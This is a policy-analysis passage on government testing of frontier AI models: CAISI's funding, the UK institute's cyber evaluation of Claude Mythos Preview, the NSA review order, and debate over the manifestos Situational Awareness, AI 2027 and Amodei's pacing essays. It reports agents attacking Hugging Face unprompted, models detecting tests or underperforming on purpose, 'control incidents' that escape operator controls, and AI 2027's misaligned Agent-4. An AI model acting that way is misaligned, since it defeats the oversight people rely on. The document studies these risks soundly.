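CAISI also has very little money, with about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. That consists of a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). Transformer puts the UK institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, which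 would be a little under $90 million, and its staff at more than three times the size. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's funding to only $20 million, because a procedural rule stopped lawmakers from proposing more.

### One test from start to finish

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, as a model with exceptional skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how British testers examined it. Some information is lost at each stage of such a test, from the access agreement to the summary a senior official reads.

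British testers, like CAISI's, depend on voluntary access. A developer decides when testers get a model and which version, and it may keep improving the model afterwards. The UK institute later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did better. Anyone who relied on the first report would have underestimated the newer version, although both had the same name.

The testers' tasks included "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed any exercise before April 2025. Each exercise tests specific skills in isolation, whereas a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps.

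For a more realistic test, the institute had built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. The testers gave the model access to the network at the start, so they didn't measure how well it could get in from outside. No defenders were watching the network, and the test didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms.

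Testers also have to decide whether to keep a model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. A refusal can hide what the model is able to do, so developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST. These versions give a better measure of ability, but they don't show how hard an ordinary user would have to work to get the same help. To find that out, testers have to separately try to get around the safeguards on the version the public will use.

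The UK institute ran the attack on The Last Ones ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt (a token is a fragment of text that a model reads or writes). Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might get better results.

Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of the ten attempts and averaged 22 steps overall, so it averaged about 18 in the seven attempts it failed. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never completed all 32. A score that counted only complete attacks would rate Opus 4.6 the same as a model that completed no steps.

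Testers can also miss how a model reached its result. Sayash Kapoor, who studies tests of AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*). Earlier methods checked only whether the agent had made the right booking, he said, so testers could overlook a huge mistake along the way.

A report on the results has to explain what the scores mean. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which the institute had built to test attacks on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary computing part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. Without that explanation, a reader could easily conclude that the model can't attack such equipment.

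A busy senior official may read only a few sentences about the tests. Reading that the model had taken over a corporate network without human help would probably alarm the official, while reading that it had failed in seven of ten attempts might be reassuring, though both summaries would be accurate. The institute concluded more carefully that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access, but the testers couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

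### What three successes in ten can prove

The newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing*. It was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the older version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones.

| Model | Simulated network | Complete attacks | 95% interval for the true success rate |
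|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap so much that the newer one may be no better at The Last Ones. If the versions were equally capable, chance would split their nine successes at least this unevenly about 37 percent of the time. The newer version's success at Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

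It is much more certain that the ability exists, since one success would prove it. Even if the first version's true success rate were only 7 percent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, though, failed attempts might alert the defenders.

The three successes are enough for an official to decide whether to warn hospitals and banks, but finding out how much more dangerous the newest version is would take many more attempts.

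Some skeptics doubt that such results matter much in practice, and they are right that a test score isn't a forecast. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* cites their argument that GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet led to no catastrophe when it launched. But the lack of a catastrophe doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, because safeguards, ordinary defenses or attackers' slowness to adopt a new tool could also explain it.

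### How a result reaches a decision-maker

In Britain, the UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. CAISI's findings reach the top of the US government less directly, and since June 2026 the agency hasn't been able to publish them. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who told it to stop, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. Some officials saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing. OpenAI lobbied the administration to preserve CAISI's power.

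In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISI still wasn't publishing and had no permanent director. Chris Fall, who had taken over after the White House pushed out Collin Burns, had resigned after a few months. Two unnamed former officials said that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Some people think this arrangement could bring CAISI more prominence and money, while critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings the industry dislikes. Both could happen. Senior officials are more likely to hear about results if the testers report to the White House, but outsiders can't check how officials use unpublished results.

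Test results can also reach officials but have little effect. Fall had reportedly received a briefing on the technical abilities of Anthropic's newest models when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on them in June 2026. His office seems to have run its own test days before Anthropic took the models offline. Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision and attributes it to a struggle among people with access to the president. This conclusion is plausible but hard to confirm, because Transformer relies partly on other outlets' reporting and nobody has published the evaluations.

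The government and the companies also had no agreed scale for the severity of a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. One source told Axios that such a scale might have prevented the export controls. Without one, officials can't easily judge whether a jailbreak that testers report is a routine flaw or an emergency.

It is also unclear what a government review decides. Officials asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and the company negotiated with them before releasing it widely in July. The White House then said that it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. That position is legally consistent with a voluntary system, but OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose access to its own market for more than two weeks, so it had a strong reason to wait until officials were satisfied.

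### The June order and the August framework

Executive Order 14409 shifted government testing toward the security agencies. The NSA's director designates the covered frontier models, but the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also help develop the classified test and set the threshold, according to the text published by the Federal Register. Developers can ask whether a model they are still building would be covered, and can help choose the "trusted partners" that receive a covered model after the government does. CISA must also help state governments, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate, because models that can find flaws for attackers can also help defenders find them.

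The order's 30-day review comes before a model's release to the trusted partners, not before its public release as press reports often say. The government could therefore have a model for much longer than a month before the public does. The order doesn't oblige a company to hand over an unreleased model, although Breaking Defense (2026) reported that companies can't opt out of NSA oversight. The NSA has to maintain its test whether or not companies cooperate, and it could presumably run the test on any model already on sale.

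The order relies on existing budgets. The Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 money to run the order's clearinghouse for software flaws, according to the Congressional Research Service. The service also warns that a government collection of sensitive model details and cyber-threat data would be a target for attackers.

A policy proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that the NSA both helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the government can catch a mistake that could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. Developers can't examine the test or check that the NSA applies it equally to their competitors, so they may decide not to take part.

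Under the proposal, federally funded research centers would run the tests and the NSA would keep the final decision. Several of these centers already do classified cyber work for the Pentagon. The proposal suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year, at least twice CAISI's whole budget. The centers depend on the Pentagon for money, not on AI companies, so they would probably find it easier to contradict a developer than to contradict the NSA.

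On August 3, 2026, the day before its meeting with the companies, the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework. It wouldn't disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies facing review, had already submitted edits to a draft. Company input is unsurprising in a voluntary arrangement, but outsiders can't see whether the edits weakened the framework.

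Five Democratic senators asked the administration how it determines that a model is a security risk, which agencies decide, what legal authority they use for export controls and what recourse companies have. The framework might answer some of these questions, but it was still not public on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

On October 16, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for a related problem, incidents that arise while companies train or test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. They advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, and to be able to shut agents down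 quickly. The practices can help a developer prepare for an escape, but they don't explain how the NSA will judge its model.

The companies that signed the September accord have also agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, to monitor model safety. They set the date at a meeting with officials on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outside auditors could add expertise that the government lacks, but companies can limit what the auditors see or stop using them.

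Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testers also lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review. On November 10, he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make NSA review mandatory for the models it covers. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and that companies would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, a company could release the model anyway. This would protect developers from endless delays, but a dangerous model could be released because an understaffed NSA didn't finish its review in time.

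### Where tests fall short

A low score may mean a model lacks an ability, or that the testers failed to draw it out. In its shorter cyber tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute allows only 2.5 million tokens and uses simple software to connect the model to its tools, so that it can compare results over time. It acknowledges that both choices lead it to underestimate what models can do. Testers can spend more money and try better software, but they can never prove that someone else wouldn't have got more out of the model.

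A model may also recognize that it is in a test and behave differently. Invented names or the absence of ordinary office traffic might reveal that a network is simulated. This is most worrying in tests of behavior, because a model that follows its instructions when it detects a test may not follow them elsewhere. It matters less when testers find a dangerous ability, because a model couldn't take over a network without the skill to do so. But a model could deliberately perform below its ability. Testers can make simulations more realistic, but officials should still be more cautious about a reassuring result than an alarming one.

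Tests can become too easy as well. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the UK institute's six longest short-form tasks, each of which would take a human expert at least eight hours. Without the token limit, the newest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate how long a task they can handle. In February 2026, it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would grow almost sixfold in the year that a testing body might spend building a harder test. The institute is working on networks with active defenders, which should remain difficult for longer.

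Tests can also miss dangers they weren't designed to find. The order's threshold depends on cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but had mediocre hacking skills would not count as a covered frontier model. CAISI can still test such a model by agreement with its developer, and Gottheimer's bill would extend the NSA's review to biological, chemical and radiological weapons. A test of hacking skill might also miss an agent's tendency to act without instructions, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Kapoor told the Associated Press that testers still have no standard process for checking how safely agents act in the real world.

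Officials who rely on a classified result have to trust the testers, because outside scientists can't repeat the tests. Some secrecy is justified, because attackers could learn from a detailed account of how a model broke into a network, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold. But the government could publish the number of attempts, the token budget and the main limitations without revealing the attack, as the UK institute did for Mythos Preview.

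### The request to test models before Britain

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office, according to *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (Stan, 2026). The evidence for the request is stronger than for most stories about the Trump White House. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026), and a British official then confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg.

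The administration official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. This is plausible, since whoever first gets a model that finds software flaws has a head start in fixing or exploiting them. The official also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies".

The same official said the US had followed this policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy hadn't stopped British testers from contributing to earlier releases. Transformer reported in July that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. American testers may still have seen those models first, or found flaws that the companies didn't publish.

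Anthropic appears to have complied with the September request. It withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK institute, whose director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access. The institute's large staff and budget couldn't make up for this loss. Anthropic announced that only some US organizations could use the model and that it was working with the government to add more partners in the US and abroad.

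The policy could also leave American officials with less information. If a US review takes a month and the developer doesn't postpone its release, British testers will have less time to find flaws that the developer could still fix. CAISI and the UK institute have agreed to share research and testing, so American officials could lose some of those findings too.

Cairncross was also among the officials who had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. The two requests suggest that the White House wants to learn about powerful models first and to control who else learns about them. They are weaker evidence that senior officials want to read evaluations, because an office that mainly wants to repair government networks can use a new model to do so without first reading its evaluation results.

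## What the manifestos argue, and how their forecasts have fared

Government tests measure existing models, but officials also have to plan for models that nobody has built yet. Much of what they hear about those comes from manifestos. A manifesto combines a forecast and a demand on government with a story about how events will unfold.

Other documents usually lack at least one of these. Technical reports mainly present measurements. Think tank papers recommend policies but seldom describe how the next five years might unfold. Open letters make a demand but leave out most of the forecast, as the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the largest models did.

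Some texts are harder to classify. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) came out of 12 months' work on how Washington could set up and secure a national AI project, so it is close to a think-tank paper, though it shares most of its premises with the essay it calls an "influential manifesto". The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* had a forecast and a story but no policy program. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, later helped write a policy plan, published in July 2026, that called for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. The plan would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

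### From more computing power to AGI by 2027

The "influential manifesto" is *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling very capable AI. It is 165 pages long, and he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI by the time he published it, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He says he drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. The people he thanks include Collin Burns, who ran CAISI for four days in April 2026.

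Aschenbrenner argues that more computing power and better methods will produce AGI by about 2027. He expects AI to then take over AI research and soon produce superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people. He argues that superintelligence will give whoever has it decisive military power, so the US government will have to secure the laboratories and take charge. An official who gave each of these four steps a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were right, should give all four together about a 24 percent chance. That is still high enough to justify some preparation.

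In the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), Aschenbrenner measures AI progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Developers had been increasing the computing power used to train their best models by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. Better algorithms had about the same effect as another threefold increase each year. Together, these trends amount to one order of magnitude a year, which would be a 10,000-fold increase over the four years to the end of 2027.

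His headline figure is ten times larger, at about 100,000-fold. He considers a hundredfold increase in hardware very likely by the end of 2027 and a thousandfold increase plausible, though his best guess seems to depend on the latter. He estimates that an increase about as large as his headline figure separated GPT-2, which he compares to a preschooler, from GPT-4, which he compares to a smart high-school student. He argues that another increase of that size could produce a model that does the work of an AI researcher.

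He also expects gains from what he calls "unhobbling", or removing handicaps that keep a model from using abilities it already has. For example, a model may solve a hard problem if it can work through the steps but fail if it has to answer at once. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested how well the base model behind GPT-4 could carry out tasks as an agent. The model succeeded 5 percent of the time on its own, 20 percent with the extra training OpenAI added before release, and nearly 40 percent with later training and better tools.

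The argument is weakest where it links computing power to human abilities. The trends show how much computing power developers put into their models, but not how many orders of magnitude it would take to match an AI researcher. Aschenbrenner fills this gap by comparing models to schoolchildren, a comparison he himself calls flawed. GPT-4 could pass exams that most teenagers fail, but it could not do a summer job. He answers that models have become more capable with every increase in computing power so far, and that skeptics have repeatedly been wrong about tasks they said AI would never do.

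Training data is a more concrete problem. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, while a large public copy of the web contained about 30 trillion after some duplicates were removed. Developers therefore couldn't grow their data tenfold again just by collecting more text. Aschenbrenner expected them to find other methods, such as having models practice on problems, as Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did by playing against itself, but he admitted there was "a very real chance things stall out".

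The critic in *The AI guys meet national security* says he doesn't know where the technology's limit is, and that an honest Aschenbrenner wouldn't claim to know either. This uncertainty is a good reason to doubt any precise date for AGI, but it doesn't show that AGI is far away, because the technology might reach AGI before it reaches its limit.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner next claims, in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), that hundreds of millions of automated researchers could fit a decade of progress in algorithms into less than a year. He considers several obstacles, including a shortage of computing power for experiments, and concludes that none would definitely slow that progress.

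Experiments are the most serious of these obstacles, because researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works. A million extra researchers who all need the same chips may mostly wait in line. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this objection with a standard formula from economics. Let *C* be computing power and *L* be research labor, set both to 1 today, and give them equal weight. The pace of progress is then

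(0.5 × *C*^ρ + 0.5 × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, each limits what the other can achieve. As *L* grows without limit and *C* stays at 1, the second term shrinks to zero and the pace approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). With ρ at −0.2 the limit is 32 times today's pace, which agrees with Forethought's figure of about 30.

| ρ | Fastest possible progress, with computing power fixed | A decade of progress in one year? |
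|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | About 1,000 times today's pace | Yes |
| −0.2 | About 30 times | Yes |
| −0.3 | About 10 times | Barely |
| −0.5 | 4 times | No |
| −1 | 2 times | No |

Aschenbrenner's claim requires progress to become about ten times as fast. With ρ at −0.2, that would take roughly 800 times as much research labor as today, far less than he expects to be available. The claim fails only if ρ is below about −0.3. Nobody can yet measure ρ for a laboratory in which AI does nearly all the research, so the formula clarifies the disagreement between the two sides but doesn't settle it. It also doesn't account for the automated researchers using chips that could otherwise run experiments.

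### Military power and the government project

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and he thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. His examples include superhuman hacking and swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy a country's nuclear weapons before it could use them.

However clever its new weapons are, a military has to build and test them and train people to use them. A country with nuclear submarines at sea could also retaliate against a far more advanced enemy. Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence would speed up factories as well as design, and might find the submarines. But Dubach points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner still wants nuclear deterrence to protect American data centers from attack. If nuclear weapons can do that, a rival's may also deter the United States from exploiting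 its lead.

In the last step of his argument, *The Project* (2024), he predicts that the government will take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. His reasons are that a startup can't defend itself against Chinese intelligence, that a chief executive shouldn't command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal, and that competing companies won't slow down on their own when safety tests look bad. He calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that he is predicting a government project rather than recommending one. But he is clearly recommending it too, since he describes it as the only sane option.

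*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* finds the technical premises believable but denies that a state takeover follows. Governments can also control important technology by buying it, regulating it, restricting its export or requiring security checks for the people who work on it. Aschenbrenner's own version is looser than the name suggests, because he says the government's relationship with AI companies might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Dubach therefore overstates it by calling it the largest peacetime nationalization in American history. The looseness also makes the forecast easier to fulfill, since a large enough defense contract might count.

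A government project could also concentrate power. Aschenbrenner trusts courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders because these checks have lasted for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". But the checks on government depend partly on the people who carry out orders. In a footnote, he warns that a company could attempt a coup without its employees' help once AI has replaced most of them. The same would apply to a president whose soldiers and officials were mostly AI systems.

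Aschenbrenner concedes that the government might be bad at the job. After Einstein warned Franklin Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research money. But Aschenbrenner argues that the alternative would be worse.

### The charge that the essay feeds an arms race

Aschenbrenner published his essay openly, so people in Beijing can read it too. If American officials believe that a lead of a few months will determine the course of the century, they have a reason to hurry and to accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Chinese officials who learn of this belief then have a reason to hurry too, and their reaction would seem to confirm what the Americans feared. A forecast can be self-fulfilling in this way even if its premises were weak.

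An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that if AGI is a decade away, nobody needs to take desperate steps to win a race by 2027. Researchers and diplomats could use the extra years to work on safety and build trust. An official who wrongly expects AGI by 2027 might therefore give up that time.

Aschenbrenner answers that the race is coming anyway, because China's leaders will notice what AI can do whether or not he points it out. He also thinks a country can "spend some of our lead" on safety if it is well ahead, but not if the race is close. He wants the United States to offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they give up their own superintelligence projects, much as it did with civilian nuclear power in the 1950s.

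This answer is reasonable if a race was already certain, but that is disputed. Laboratories were competing before June 2024, so he didn't start the commercial race, but he may have encouraged officials to treat it as a military one. His investment firm also gives him a financial interest in others believing that AGI is close, although the firm would lose money if he persuaded everyone and turned out to be wrong.

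### AI 2027 and its two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turns similar premises into a month-by-month story. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. On the scenario's website, he and his colleagues report that more than a year before ChatGPT came out, he predicted the rise of chain-of-thought reasoning, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping export controls on AI chips. They also admit that he got many things wrong.

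In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI agents that get steadily better at AI research, while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, tries to catch up. By mid-2027 the agents do most of OpenBrain's research and have made it about ten times as fast. OpenBrain then creates Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher whose goals differ from those of its makers, and the people in charge find evidence that they can't trust it.

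The two endings depend on what those people do next. In "Race", they keep using Agent-4 because they fear losing to China, and its successors eventually kill nearly everyone. In "Slowdown", they restrict Agent-4, bring in outside researchers and build systems whose reasoning people can monitor. The United States keeps its lead and reaches an agreement with China.

A detailed story is easier to remember and check than a general warning, but each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. Eli Lifland, a co-author, accepted this trade-off in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said that he and his colleagues had wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that specific hypotheses are useful even if a particular one is unlikely. The scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. Readers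 can easily mistake the title for a firm prediction.

People who are even more worried object to the happy ending. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has warned about superintelligence for two decades. Its response, *Thoughts on AI 2027*, praises the forecast but calls only the "Race" ending realistic, and says the "Slowdown" ending depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". If so, an official could take false comfort from "Slowdown", in which one timely decision by a few people rescues everyone.

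### Amodei's case for a slower pace

Dario Amodei has published a manifesto almost every few months in 2026, and his position has changed along the way. In January he published "The Adolescence of Technology", a 20,000-word essay (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). Amodei wrote that AI "better than humans at essentially everything" could be two years away, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. He worried about AI seizing power, governments using it for repression and individuals using it to make biological weapons. He proposed chip export controls, safety research and transparency rules, which Kahn thought more valuable than the warnings.

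By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he first proposed that AI companies slow down.

He gave two reasons for the change: AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

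His plan has three parts:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where antitrust or other law stands in the way.
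- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei opposed slowing down in 2023 because he thought researchers had nothing useful to do with the time. He writes that studying the models of that period to solve the problems of dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn from them. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The companies would spend it on alignment, testing, careful operations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*.

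Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is also an interested party. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he proposed slowing the race down. How much a slowdown would help Anthropic depends on the rule. Requiring every company to improve its models at the same reduced rate would let Anthropic keep its lead, while restricting only the most capable models would let competitors catch up. Amodei says that coordination would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which suggests something closer to the first rule.

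Officials have to take only some of the essay on trust. Outside investigators have examined the Hugging Face attack, so officials don't need to rely on Anthropic's word for his account of it. His forecast about the internet rests largely on his own judgment. His promise about evaluators falls in between, because outsiders can check whether he keeps it.

Amodei has so far kept part of his promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. The blogger Zvi welcomes the promise in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but reports that companies are not giving evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets.

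The November essay proposes legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It also proposes speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei still rejects a complete pause. He argues that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that the benefits are too large to give up, and that companies can build AI safely. Zvi complains that Amodei asserts this last point without explaining it. The complaint is fair, because the case for slowing down rather than pausing depends on that point. If nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, building it more slowly may only postpone the disaster, unless researchers use the time to find out how.

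The third part of the plan also needs cooperation from Beijing. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, dismissed the September essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Amodei makes this interpretation easier by calling for tight chip export controls in the same plan.

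### Two texts against alarm

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, published his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He argues that technology and free markets are the main sources of human progress, and that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that faster progress would have prevented. He lists enemies of progress, including the precautionary principle and "trust and safety" work. The text only partly fits the definition of a manifesto above, because it makes hardly any dated forecasts.

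Andreessen's argument about lost lives deserves more attention than his list of enemies. People notice deaths caused by a new technology more readily than deaths caused by its late arrival. Amodei makes the same point about his father, who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The two men disagree about what else a delay would achieve. Andreessen would be right to oppose a one-year slowdown if it only postponed cures, but if it also reduced the chance of a catastrophe by even one percentage point, it could save more lives than were lost to the delay. He offers no estimate of that chance, so his conclusion follows only for readers who already consider it negligible.

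Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more careful forecast in *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month as *AI 2027*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change a great deal, but over decades. After a method is invented, companies still have to build products with it, and people have to change how they work. Factories, for example, took roughly 40 years to reorganize around electric motors.

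"AI as Normal Technology" also distinguishes intelligence from power. It argues that a very capable system can do little damage if it has limited access and people can monitor it and switch it off. The paper therefore predicts that much of future human work will consist of controlling AI. It advises governments to make society more resilient, for example by strengthening cyber defenses, and to avoid drastic measures that only make sense if superintelligence is near. It also warns that trying to keep AI in a few hands would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

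Kokotajlo and colleagues would answer that an explosion in AI research could happen inside one company, without waiting for slow-moving customers. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply mostly to hospitals, banks and factories, while a laboratory can install a new research agent the afternoon it becomes available. Narayanan and Kapoor can still point out that computing power for experiments is scarce, and that a superhuman AI researcher can't take over hospitals or armies unless people connect it to them.

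The attack on Hugging Face counts somewhat against their view, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company before the public could use the model. But the damage was small, and better defenses might have stopped the attack, which supports their advice about resilience. One incident isn't enough to show which of the two positions is right.

### How the capability forecasts have fared

*AI 2027* makes its forecasts unusually easy to check. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events and concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

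| What *AI 2027* predicted for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualized revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| A $500 billion valuation in June | OpenAI reached it by October |
| Rapid growth in the length of coding tasks that models complete 80% of the time | 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast, but 0.66 times the pace on the graph the authors had published, which contained an error |
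| A lead of 3 to 9 months for the top company | 0 to 2 months between the top American companies |

A different way of averaging the same results gives 75 percent, or 84 percent for the median prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less central than what the models could do. People who grade their own work usually choose the more flattering method, so this choice makes them more credible.

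The scenario had AI research taking off during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would come about 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and after adjusting for that they estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was the early 2030s.

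The scenario also did well on most of its predictions without numbers, but these are weaker evidence of forecasting skill. As predicted, AI agents became useful to programmers, while most people ignored them for everyday errands. Other statements were already true in April 2025, and the authors call one of them "an easy one". The scenario also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 in which a model became hostile to users without prompting. A possible exception came in 2025, when Grok called itself "MechaHitler", though users had partly provoked it.

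Other forecasters made similar errors. Respondents to a 2025 survey expected the best model to score 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by December, but it scored 81. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading companies by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make the most aggressive predictions on benchmarks. Epoch AI didn't think forecasters as a whole should change their views much because of one year's overshoot.

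Models improved less on some tests than the optimists expected, but brought in more revenue. That is hard to reconcile with a simple version of *AI as Normal Technology*, in which adoption should lag behind ability. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that software companies buy new tools faster than almost anyone else, so early revenue is weak evidence of how quickly hospitals will adopt AI.

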